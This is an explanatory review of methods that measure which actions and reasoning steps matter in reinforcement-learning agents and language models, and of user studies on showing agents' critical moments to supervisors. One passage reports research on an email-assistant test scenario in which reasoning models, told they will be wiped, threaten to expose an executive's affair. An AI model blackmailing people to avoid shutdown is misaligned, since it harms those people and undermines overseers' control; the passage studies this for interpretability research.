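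The method can also identify the actions responsible for a successful episode, by finding the fewest changes that would have brought the return below the target. This helps when actions can replace each other. For the delivery robot that needs only one of its two charging stops, the method would report both stops together.

This is close to the philosophical idea of an *actual cause*. Roughly, a set of actions is an actual cause if changing them while keeping all other actions the same would have changed the outcome, and changing only some of them would not. Applying that definition directly requires knowing the causal model and the exact chance events. Lally and colleagues know neither, so they require a change that works on average under every model they consider possible.

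### Small changes to continuous actions

Counting changed actions makes little sense for insulin doses or engine thrust, where almost every action could be slightly different. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look instead for a sequence of actions that earns more reward and stays close to the original. They measure the distance between two sequences as

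D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

where aₜ is the original action at step t, a′ₜ is the new one, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method trains a new policy to maximise the reward minus a multiple of this distance.

In one example, a simulated diabetes patient receives insulin every three minutes for an hour, and the reward depends on how well blood sugar stays within a healthy range. The recorded doses earned a reward of 12.8. The best of three alternatives earned 13.7, with a distance of 1.13. It also followed a rule the user can impose, to give 0.03 units whenever blood sugar fell below a certain level.

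The distance adds up relative changes, so changing 20 doses by 5% each counts about as much as doubling one dose. The result may be a slightly different treatment plan in which no single dose stands out as important.

Dong and colleagues rerun the simulation from the same state with new chance events, rather than using a causal model, so a better result may partly be luck. Resampling a language model's answer from an earlier step has the same limitation.

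In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they generated several new runs for each recorded one and counted a success if any new run earned more reward. Their method succeeded in 81% of cases, but rerunning the original policy succeeded in 61%. A higher reward in a new run is therefore weak evidence that the changed actions caused the improvement.

### How an earlier action shapes a later choice

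An action can also matter because it leads the agent to choose differently later. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* measures this effect, which it calls *temporal importance*. The method learns from recorded runs how each part of the state depends on earlier states and actions. It assumes that chance adds some amount to each prediction. For example, if the model predicts a crop weight of 0.40 and the actual weight was 0.44, chance added 0.04, and the replay adds the same amount.

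The method then changes an earlier action by a small amount δ, follows the effects forward, and calculates

temporal importance = |new later action − actual later action| / δ

In one test problem, an agent waters a crop and gives more water when the crop is heavier, so today's watering affects tomorrow's through the crop's growth. We can estimate this effect from the published equations. On the example day, the agent gives 0.67 units of water. Extra water would raise the crop's weight by about 0.0036 per unit, and each unit of weight raises the next watering by about 1.18. If the weather stays the same, the temporal importance is 0.0036 × 1.18, or about 0.004. Today's watering therefore has almost no influence on tomorrow's decision, though it may affect the harvest.

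An experiment with Blackjack measured how earlier moves in a single game affected the agent's last decision. Moves closer to that decision were more important. The player's hand was about equally important throughout, because an extra point early in the game is still there at the end.

The results for earlier moves are hard to interpret. The agent can only draw a card or stick, and sticking ends the game. If it had stuck earlier, there would have been no last decision to influence.

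The Blackjack scores also measure changes in the action value rather than in the action itself, which can mislead people about what a policy relies on. Pests lower the action value by reducing the harvest, but the watering agent ignores them. Scores based on the action can instead miss something the policy relies on. At most steps in Blackjack, adding one point to the hand didn't change the agent's move, so the hand scored zero even though the agent depends on it.

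The researchers recommend using changes in the action by default and changes in the action value as a supplement. By that standard, the Blackjack experiment does not show whether the earlier moves influenced the agent's last decision or only its chances of winning.

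## Scoring the steps of language models

Researchers can treat a language model as an agent too. The state is the text so far, including the user's question. The action is what the model writes next, which can be a token (a word or part of a word), a sentence, or a call to a tool such as a search engine. The reward might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If a language model isn't using tools, researchers can easily return it to an earlier state by cutting off the text at that point and letting the model continue. But they can't list all the available actions. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so we would learn very little from comparing a sentence with the worst action or with an equally weighted average of all actions. Researchers instead sample alternatives from the model, so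 that they compare the sentence with text the model might plausibly have written.

### Cutting the reasoning before a sentence

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, scored the sentences in these chains by their effect on the final answer. They chose ten maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because a sentence can't change much if the model always gets the same result. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with an average length of 144 sentences. They scored a sentence as follows:

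1. Cut the text just before the sentence, let the model continue to a final answer 100 times, and record how often it gives each answer.
2. Do the same with the text cut just after the sentence.
3. Measure the difference between the two sets of answers with the KL divergence, as for an agent's choices before and after it loses an action.

The result, D(without, with), is the *resampling importance*.

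Suppose the model splits its answers 0.9/0.1 between two options with the sentence, and 0.6/0.4 without it. The score is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the sentence had no effect, chance differences between two sets of 100 continuations would still give a score of about 0.01. The score is never negative, so a sentence that makes the wrong answer more likely can score as high as one that makes the right answer more likely.

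Cutting the text off just before a sentence doesn't always remove the sentence, because the model may write it again. Suppose it does so in 80% of the continuations. The answers from the cut text are then split 0.84/0.16, and the score drops from 0.31 to 0.017. The advantage has the same weakness, since it was zero for the driver who always took the exit.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations that start with a sentence that has a different meaning. The score, which they call *counterfactual importance*, is again 0.31 in this example. To compare meanings, they use a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and count two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median for the dataset. Filtering this way leaves fewer continuations, only 20 of the 100 in the example. The similarity measure may also treat two sentences as equivalent when they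 differ in one crucial number.

### Plans score higher than calculations

Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier step ("Wait, I made a mistake") scored highest. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, although they make up more than half of all sentences.

An older method gives a different ranking. The researcher interrupts the model after each sentence, makes it answer immediately, and measures how much each new sentence changes the answers. By this measure, calculations matter most. But a calculation often follows almost automatically from an earlier plan. If the model has to answer right after stating the plan, it hasn't done the calculation yet, so the method attributes the effect of choosing that plan to the calculation.

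One of the problems was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model's chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it set out to convert the number to decimal first. Forced answers did not reveal the importance of this sentence.

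Bogdan and colleagues also scored the effect of one sentence on a later one. The score is the chance that the later sentence appears, in similar words, after the original sentence, minus the chance that it appears after a different one. If the model states the decimal value in 90% of continuations after deciding to convert the number, and in 30% otherwise, the decision's effect on that later sentence is 0.6.

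As a check, the researchers looked at the model's *attention*, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. Some parts of the network concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. They also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how this changed the model's predictions for later sentences. Both measures correlated only weakly with the resampling results (average rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.20).

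The finding about plans comes mainly from 20 solutions to ten maths problems. Larger studies would need a lot of computation, since scoring every sentence in a solution of average length takes about 14,000 continuations.

### Ideas that come back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) point out that counterfactual importance can understate an idea's effect, because a model that starts with a different sentence may return to the removed idea a few sentences later. Suppose the model returns to the idea in 80% of continuations, and the 0.6/0.4 split occurs only in the other 20%. The score is then 0.017 again, even though the idea has a large effect.

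They measure how persistent an idea is with a *resilience* score:

1. Cut the text before the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the removed one.
3. If the two are similar enough, cut the text there and let the model continue again.
4. Stop when the idea no longer appears, or after a maximum number of attempts. The resilience is the number of times it came back.

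The improved score, *counterfactual++ importance*, uses only the continuations in which nothing similar to the removed sentence appears at any later point:

D(answers when the idea never appears, answers with the sentence)

Macar and colleagues applied this method to a test scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant. The model reads that an executive called Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him. The researchers took 20 such responses from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times to find out whether statements such as "My primary goal is survival" led to the blackmail.

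With ordinary counterfactual importance, all types of sentence scored about the same. With the new score, sentences in which the model planned what to do stood out, while statements about survival scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 and were the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Macar and colleagues conclude that statements about survival are more likely to be justifications added afterwards than causes of the blackmail. They caution that a model might still be acting to preserve itself without writing this down, and that they studied only one scenario in this way.

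The high score for plans is harder to interpret. If a model decides early on to write a polite appeal, its reasoning doesn't need a plan to threaten Kyle. The plan's absence may then be a result of that decision, not its cause. Selecting continuations by what happens later can therefore exaggerate a sentence's effect. The same selection would probably have raised the score for survival statements, so their low score is more convincing.

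### Replacements the model could have written

A researcher could also test a model's reasoning by inserting a handwritten sentence such as "But is that ethical?" Macar and colleagues compared this with sampling many possible next sentences from the model at the same point and picking ones with the intended meaning. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. The sampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

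The models often ignored text that didn't fit. In the blackmail scenario, 24% to 28% of the unnatural insertions had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11% of the sampled ones. The pattern reversed in maths problems, where models ignored 32% of the sampled sentences but only 9% of the handwritten ones. A weak reaction to an inserted sentence is therefore poor evidence that the idea behind it doesn't matter.

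A sentence can also precede the same outcome almost every time without causing it. In another experiment, a model decided whether to interview job candidates. After writing "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because rejection was already almost certain. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because it clarified that the decision wasn't about hiring him. Macar and colleagues measured each effect by subtracting the chance of a yes just before the sentence from the chance just after it. This difference is the sentence's advantage if a yes counts as a reward of 1.

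### Influence spread over many sentences

Sometimes no single sentence determines the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They picked 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model finish.

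The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the original reasoning was kept. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as whether to reconsider a step. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning with a hint. A list of the highest-scoring sentences would miss most of this kind of influence.

### Deleting steps from finished reasoning

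In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) call a step important if the model needs it to reach the right answer. They studied five models on two sets of maths problems, using only correct solutions to problems that the models could rarely solve without reasoning. They first removed any step that gave away the answer and cut off the text where the model could already answer correctly. They then deleted further steps one by one, keeping a deletion if the model still answered correctly in at least four out of five attempts and the remaining text was still reasonably natural for the model.

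The steps left at the end made up 18% to 31% of the shortened reasoning on average, depending on the model and the problems. The order of deletion affected the result:

| How the researchers chose what to delete first | Share of steps left |
|---|---|
| Least influence on later steps, measured inside the model | 18–31% |
| Random order | 22–33% |
| Least important according to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31–43% |

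Gemini did worse than a random order for all five models on both sets of problems, which suggests that the importance of a step is hard to judge by reading it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the random method could try deleting any step, while the other two first made a selection. Random deletion also came close to the best method, so several sets of steps may be enough for the right answer.

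Nikankin and colleagues found that the model nearly always still got the answer right when they deleted one step, or replaced it with filler text or a paraphrase, and left the other steps unchanged. They attribute this to redundancy in the reasoning, which lets the model recover the missing information from other steps. Steps, like actions with good substitutes, can therefore look unimportant when tested one at a time and still matter as a group.

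This is consistent with the high scores for plans in *Thought Anchors*, because deletion tests whether the answer still depends on a sentence once the reasoning is finished, while resampling tests whether the sentence changed the course of the reasoning. Deleting sentence 13 from the finished solution to the binary problem would leave the whole conversion to decimal in place, so the model could still read off the answer. *Thought Anchors* also discards everything after the sentence, so the model may never start the conversion.

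### Importance inside the network

Testing steps by deleting them takes many runs, so Nikankin and colleagues looked for a faster way to recognise the important ones. They trained a small network, called a *probe*, to distinguish important steps from removable ones using the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a step. Half of the steps in the test were important, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

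The probe was right 80% to 84% of the time, while Gemini reached 60% at most, even when it could read the whole solution. The probe's accuracy fell to between 57% and 76% when the model processed a step without the question and the earlier reasoning.

A model's activations at one step can't depend on later text, so the probe can often predict that a step will be needed before the model has written anything that uses it. A probe could also predict which steps mattered to one model from the activations of another model reading the same text, about as accurately as from the first model's own.

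The researchers had used signals from inside the model to decide which steps were important, so the probe might have learned to reproduce those signals. To rule this out, they trained new probes on the results of random deletion, and accuracy was still 75% to 83%. However, they left out steps of intermediate importance, which makes the task easier than sorting every step in a solution. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, only that it is present in the activations.

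### Training on the decisions that matter

When a language model works as an agent, an action is usually a whole tool call. A common way to train such agents is *GRPO*, which has the agent attempt the same question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. Every step in an attempt gets the same credit, so a pointless search is reinforced if the attempt succeeds.

Shen and colleagues developed CARL to train web-search agents mainly on the decisions that affect the outcome. They define a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward across actions sampled from the policy. Because calculating criticality takes too much computation during training, they use entropy instead, which they estimate by sampling several actions and averaging −ln(probability) per token.

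In their test, critical states had clearly higher entropy than other states. The reported effect size implies that a randomly chosen critical state would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-critical one about 71% of the time. Entropy is therefore useful for deciding where to concentrate training, but unreliable for judging a single decision.

CARL trains an agent on each question as follows:

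1. Let the agent make a few complete attempts.
2. Go back to the state with the fewest sampled actions relative to its entropy, and let the agent continue from there with a new action. Repeat until the question has a fixed number of finished attempts, such as 16.
3. Estimate the expected reward of each state by averaging over the branches that lead on from it. The credit for an action is the expected reward after it minus the expected reward before it.
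4. Update the policy only on actions from states where the agent tried more than one.

If the expected reward is 0.5 before a search and 0.8 after it, the search gets a credit of 0.3, even if that attempt later fails.

The table compares CARL with GRPO on seven sets of questions. The score is F1, which measures how well the words in the agent's answer match those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other columns give the average number of actions per question that the agent generated during training and the number used to update the policy.

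| Model (maximum actions per attempt) | F1, GRPO | F1, CARL | Generated, GRPO | Generated, CARL | Updates, GRPO | Updates, CARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B (32) | 33.3 | 34.0 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| 7B (32) | 46.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 82 | 55 | 31 |
| 4B, reasoning (10) | 57.0 | 58.4 | 81 | 82 | 81 | 32 |
| 4B, reasoning (32) | 57.4 | 59.2 | 115 | 141 | 115 | 32 |

The improvements are modest, about one or two points for the larger models. CARL uses up to 72% fewer actions for updates, but in three of the four settings the agent generated more actions (only slightly more in one), which offsets part of the saving.

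Shen and colleagues also tried removing parts of the method for the 4B agent with a limit of ten actions. When they chose the branching points at random instead of by entropy, F1 fell from 58.4 to 56.2, slightly below GRPO. F1 was 57.5 when they included actions from low-criticality states in the updates. It fell the most, to 52.9, when they credited every action with the final reward of its attempt, so much of the benefit comes from measuring each action's own contribution.

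Most of the critical decisions were about what to search for and which page to open. Summarising a page or writing the final answer mattered less. The first few decisions also tended to matter more than later ones, presumably because a bad first search can send the agent after the wrong person.

### Replaying a task with a different tool

Agents often repeat the same short sequence of tool calls, such as listing the files in a folder and then reading one. In *CIPO*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) bundle these sequences into "skills" that the agent can call as one action. Using a skill takes fewer decisions, but it can hide intermediate results that the agent needs. The skill worked better in 37% of the states they examined and the single tool in 21%, with little difference in the rest. Agents trained with GRPO didn't learn to tell these situations apart.

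CIPO gives the agent a direct comparison:

1. Let the agent attempt a task, and find the first point where it could have used a skill instead of a single tool, or the reverse.
2. Restart from the same text, swap the action, and let the agent finish the task.
3. Subtract the reward of the original run from the reward of the new one.
4. Scale this difference and limit its size, then add it to the new run's reward and subtract it from the original's.

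Suppose the original run gets a reward of 0.5 and the new one 0.9, and the limit on the adjustment is 0.1. The rewards used for training become 0.4 and 1.0, so the agent learns a stronger preference for the swapped action.

Averaged over three benchmarks and two models, agents trained with CIPO succeeded in 36.5% of tasks. Agents trained with GRPO succeeded in 29.3% with the same number of runs per task and access to skills, and in 26.7% with single tools only. Another language model judged the results and counted partial successes, so the share of tasks fully completed may be lower. Swapping an action at a random eligible point instead of the first eligible point gave 34.9%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on choosing the first.

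Each comparison uses only one run with each action. The agent's later choices involve chance, so the difference in reward may have little to do with the swap. Over thousands of tasks, much of this noise averages out, which is good enough for training. Finding out whether one particular tool call mattered would take many runs with each action, as in *Thought Anchors*.

### Low entropy or high entropy?

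Huang and colleagues treated low entropy as a sign that a state is critical, but Shen and colleagues found higher entropy in critical states. Both can be right because they define criticality differently and study agents trained differently.

Huang and colleagues call a state critical if a random action would be much worse than the best one, even if the agent would never take a bad action. Shen and colleagues call a state critical if the outcome varies among the actions the agent tends to take. The table applies both definitions to state Y, where action 1 succeeds 90% of the time and the other three actions each succeed 30% of the time. The last column is the standard deviation of the action values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action.

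| Agent in Y | Entropy | Best minus average | Spread over its own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes all four actions equally often | 1.39 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Takes action 1 70% of the time, the others 10% each | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Takes action 1 more than 99% of the time | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The state is equally critical in all three rows under the first definition, but under the second it stops being critical once the agent has learned to take action 1, because hardly any variation is left.

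What high entropy indicates also depends on the training objective. Huang and colleagues trained with a bonus for randomness, so high entropy was a sign that the choice didn't matter. The training objective in CARL has no such bonus. A language model may spread probability across several actions because it hasn't yet learned which of them works, and those are the states where more practice can help.

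Entropy can still mislead in a language model, because different words can have the same effect. An agent that gives similar probabilities to searching for "John Dunn education" and "John Dunn university" has high entropy even if both searches return the same page.

The opposite error is more serious for someone checking an agent's behaviour. If an agent always takes action 4 in X, its entropy and the spread over its own choices are both zero, so CARL would not try any other action there. Yet any other action would raise the chance of success from 10% to at least 80%.

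## What people learn from being shown the important moments

Someone checking an agent can't watch every episode, and they couldn't learn how it behaves from a list of importance scores. Researchers therefore use the scores to choose a few moments to show. An hour of footage of a self-driving car in a traffic jam is little help if a viewer wants to know how it reacts when someone steps into the road. Some researchers make a short video of the highest-scoring moments, while others present a set of critical states with the action the agent took in each. Amir and Amir compare their videos with the highlights scouts use to judge athletes.

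### How HIGHLIGHTS makes a video

Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm builds its summary while the agent plays. With the settings from their experiments, it works as follows:

1. Run the agent through 50 simulated games. In each state, subtract the lowest action value from the highest.
2. Add the state to the summary if there are fewer than five clips so far, or if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, which it then replaces.
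3. Save a clip of 40 states that ends ten states after the important one, so that viewers see how the situation arose and what came of it.
4. Ignore the next 50 states, so that clips don't overlap.

The algorithm's last step can miss important moments. If a state barely qualifies for the summary and a far more important one follows 20 time steps later, the algorithm skips the second state.

The five clips contain 200 states. A well-played game of Pac-Man lasted about 2,000 steps in Torrey and Taylor's experiments, so 50 games of that length would contain about 100,000 states, and a viewer would see 0.2% of what the agent did.

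The highest-scoring moments may also look alike. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary. Suppose the summary includes a narrow escape from a ghost, which scores 90, and its lowest-scoring clip shows the agent eating a power pellet, which scores 40. A second, similar escape scores 80. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the pellet clip with the second escape. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the second escape with the first and, because 80 is less than 90, keeps the pellet clip.

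### Picking the better player

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the game score hidden, and chose one to play for them. They earned a small bonus for picking the better agent.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, randomly chosen clips and clips from the start of play. The odds of picking the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12.1 times as high as with opening clips. For example, if people were right 60% of the time with random clips, they would be right 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took early risks that looked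 like mistakes.

The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the middle agent with the best one. The two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and the best and worst were easy to tell apart even with random clips.

The second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the opening clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips in all three comparisons, with an overall odds ratio of 3.1. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on ordinary HIGHLIGHTS only in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, where it multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 4.2. Participants often explained this choice by mentioning a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent.

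People's confidence didn't reliably track their accuracy. In the second experiment, they were right more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

### Deciding when to take control

Safety margins can warn a supervisor during a run, while *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* tries to prepare the supervisor beforehand by showing the states that the agent treats as critical. The supervisor can then leave the agent alone in a dangerous situation that resembles one it handled well, but should take over if the situation is unlike any of the agent's critical states.

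Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to errors in a set of critical states. They made sets for Pong by hand and divided 72 people into six groups. One group saw a correct set. Four groups saw flawed sets, which had an important state missing, an unnecessary state (in a mild or a more serious version), or a wrong action. The last group saw only the statement that the agent wins 95% of its games.

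The wrong action clearly lowered people's trust and their willingness to use the agent. A missing or unnecessary state had no significant effect on either, although people in those groups took control slightly more often. With about 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Many people also intervened when they didn't need to. Almost half of those who had seen the correct set took control in a critical situation, even though they had watched the agent act correctly in similar ones.

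The second study used two trained driving policies and 60 people. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of each policy, sorted the most critical 10% into ten groups of similar states, and showed some participants the most critical state from each group. Others saw a one-minute drive or randomly chosen states. One policy had trained longer and could handle some simple traffic situations that the other couldn't, but their crash rates were close, at one per 700 steps and one per 640.

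People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups didn't distinguish between the two policies. Trust ratings showed the same pattern, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Seeing the critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy. That is useful with the better policy, but the worse one failed in at least two of the seven critical situations in the test. Showing people critical states can therefore help them rank two agents and still lead them to trust the worse one too much.

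### Recognising what an agent wants

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) asked 134 people to compare Pac-Man agents with different goals. One agent learned from the normal game score, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants had to pick the agent that would score higher in the game, describe each agent's strategy and name the objects that mattered most to it. Some participants also saw saliency maps, drawn as green highlights on the video.

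This version of Pac-Man has nine actions, and subtracting the lowest action value from the highest no longer worked well. The agents had hardly tried some actions, so the lowest value could be almost arbitrary. Huber and colleagues used the action gap instead, which would change the most important state in our example from X to Y. The action gap can still miss dangerous moments in this game, because "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect, like the two lanes into the exit.

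The table shows average results. Guessing would give 50% in the first column. The satisfaction ratings, from 1 to 5, are for the task of describing strategies.

| Summary | Picked the better agent | Score for naming important objects | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 2.50 | 3.63 |
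| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 | 3.52 |

Without saliency maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than random clips in all three columns. Saliency maps made no significant difference, though people who saw them alongside HIGHLIGHTS-DIV wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies. Most participants never mentioned the maps when they explained their answers. In pilot studies, some people took scattered highlights on the maps as a sign of a good agent that considered a lot of information, when the agent hadn't learned what to look at.

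In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) argue that important states aren't necessarily states an agent aims for. They look for *strategic states*, which serve as intermediate goals. Their method first groups states that the agent is likely to move between. Within each group, it picks states that are far apart and lie on many of the agent's likely paths to other groups.

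In a grid with four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states were the doorways. Subtracting the worst action value from the best would hardly distinguish a doorway from other states, because a step in the wrong direction adds about two moves to the path almost anywhere in the grid. Saulières's survey describes a similar approach by other researchers, who summarise a policy as a partly ordered set of landmarks that the agent tries to reach.

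Luss and colleagues tested strategic states on two agents in a small version of Pac-Man, one that hunted the ghost and one that ate the food. They analysed answers from 32 people who were asked which agent an explanation described. Participants identified the agent correctly significantly more often with strategic states than with a visual version of decision rules. They called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the rule-based ones.

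The study had no group that saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, so it doesn't test the argument against important states. Luss and colleagues support that argument with a few examples in which Pac-Man is right next to food or close to the ghost in the highest-scoring states. But Huber and colleagues found that people identified the agents' goals more often with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with random clips. One possible reason for the difference is that their clips included ten states on either side of the important one. A clip usually shows whether Pac-Man is chasing a nearby ghost or fleeing from it, which can be unclear from a single picture.

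### Showing where two agents disagree

Two good agents may consider the same moments important and do the same thing in them. Their summaries then look alike, even if the agents behave very differently the rest of the time. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore choose moments by comparing the agents directly. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, works as follows:

1. Let one agent play, and ask the other in every state what it would do.
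2. When they disagree, let the second agent take over for a few steps and record where it ends up. Then return to the state where they disagreed and continue with the first agent.
3. Score the disagreement by how far apart the two paths end in value.
4. Repeat with the agents' roles swapped, and show the highest-scoring disagreements with both paths on the screen.

For step 3, Amitai and Amir rescale each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1. The value of a state is the sum of both agents' estimates. The importance of a disagreement is then

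|V(end of first agent's path) − V(end of second agent's path)|

If the agents rate the end of one path at 0.8 and 0.7, and the end of the other at 0.3 and 0.4, the totals are 1.5 and 0.7, so the score is 0.8. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same place, the score is 0.

In the first study, 74 people compared three agents that played Frogger, a game where a frog has to cross a road and a river. The agents' average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to identify the better agent, even when one scored twice as high as the other. Many thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one of its clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries did significantly better in all three comparisons.

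Amitai and Amir had already confirmed that HIGHLIGHTS works for Frogger agents of very different skill, so its poor result here suggests that separate summaries are less useful when all the agents are reasonably good.

In the second study, 45 people judged which of two simulated cars put a higher priority on speed, distance or keeping to the right-hand lane. For one pair of cars, people did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS, mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, they did worse with DISAGREEMENTS on one question, though not significantly, because its clips showed one of the cars on an empty stretch of road. With only five clips, a coincidence like this can change what people conclude. Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the two methods in either study.

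### Ordinary behaviour

People can pick the better agent without knowing what it will do next. They can also work out which rewards an agent prioritizes, which was the task in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) instead asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in nine new states.

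The examples in these summaries were chosen to make the rest of the policy easy to infer, rather than for their importance. People who saw them still predicted only 33% to 45% of actions correctly in a medical task, where guessing would give 25%, and 37% to 38% in a grid world, where guessing would give 20%.

The results also depended on how people reasoned. In the medical task, most people looked for similar examples, and they did better with a summary designed for that approach. In the grid world, people who said they had worked out the agent's goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who looked for similar examples. These two groups had only 31 people in total, and people who understood the task better may have been more likely to think about goals.

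A summary of high-stakes moments is probably even less useful for predicting routine behaviour, because it leaves most of that behaviour out. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of choosing clips of game-playing agents. People formed wrong expectations of an agent's performance when they saw only good moments or only bad ones. They judged its general ability more accurately when they saw a mix of situations it met often and situations it met rarely.

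Even a balanced set of clips may not show how often something happens. Suppose one car crashes in 1 of 50 simulations and another crashes in 25 of 50. Both summaries could show a crash in one of their five clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV makes this more likely because it leaves out clips that resemble those already chosen. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. Showing each car's crash rate next to its clips would distinguish the two.

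More recent work has tried to summarise the whole record of an agent's behaviour. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) ran agents in small grid worlds for 50 episodes each, translated every observation and action into words, and had the language model GPT-4 Turbo describe how each agent behaved. According to one summary, an agent usually avoided obstacles but made unnecessary turns when the obstacles were close together. People identified agents at least as well from these summaries as from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, and preferred the summaries.

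A text can describe a habit that no single clip would reveal, although the language model may also invent a habit. Admoni and colleagues compared the texts with summaries by six experts and found substantial agreement. But most of their agents averaged 10 to 25 steps per episode. A record of 50 games of 2,000 steps each might be too long to use in full, and the researcher would again have to choose what to include.

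Summaries of single agents can also leave out how a team works together. In the 2025 paper *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 20 people answered questions about coordination more accurately with a summary of the whole team's tasks than with a separate graph for each agent.

What people learn from a clip also depends on what they already believe. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 2025) criticizes importance scores for ignoring this. A clip of a car stopping at a red light may have a high score, but a viewer who already expected the car to stop learns little from it. The paper proposes estimating what the viewer thinks the agent is trying to achieve, then choosing the examples that would do most to correct that belief.

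### Dangers the agent doesn't recognise

If an agent's action values don't reflect a danger, a summary based on those values won't show it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose critical states include red lights and pedestrians on a crossing, but not pedestrians who cross elsewhere. A careful passenger would notice that these pedestrians are missing and be ready to brake for them.

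The Pong study suggests that many people wouldn't notice a missing critical state. Viewers can see a wrong action in a picture, but to spot a missing state, they have to think of it themselves and realise that the agent never showed it. Even in Pong, which has only a few kinds of critical situation, a missing one didn't significantly lower people's trust. It would presumably be harder to spot in real traffic or in an unfamiliar task.

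A summary can be useful even when the agent's value estimates are poor. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people tell the two weakest Ms. Pac-Man agents apart, even though both had trained for a relatively short time. The summary included a clip of the weaker agent getting caught. The greater risk is an agent that performs well in its simulations but has never encountered the situation in which it would fail.

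A supervisor can reduce this risk by listing the dangerous situations before seeing the agent's summary, then testing the agent in each one. Huang and colleagues' participants made such a list when they marked which Pong states they considered critical. They agreed on two of the six, so people can do this without relying on the agent, at least in a simple game.
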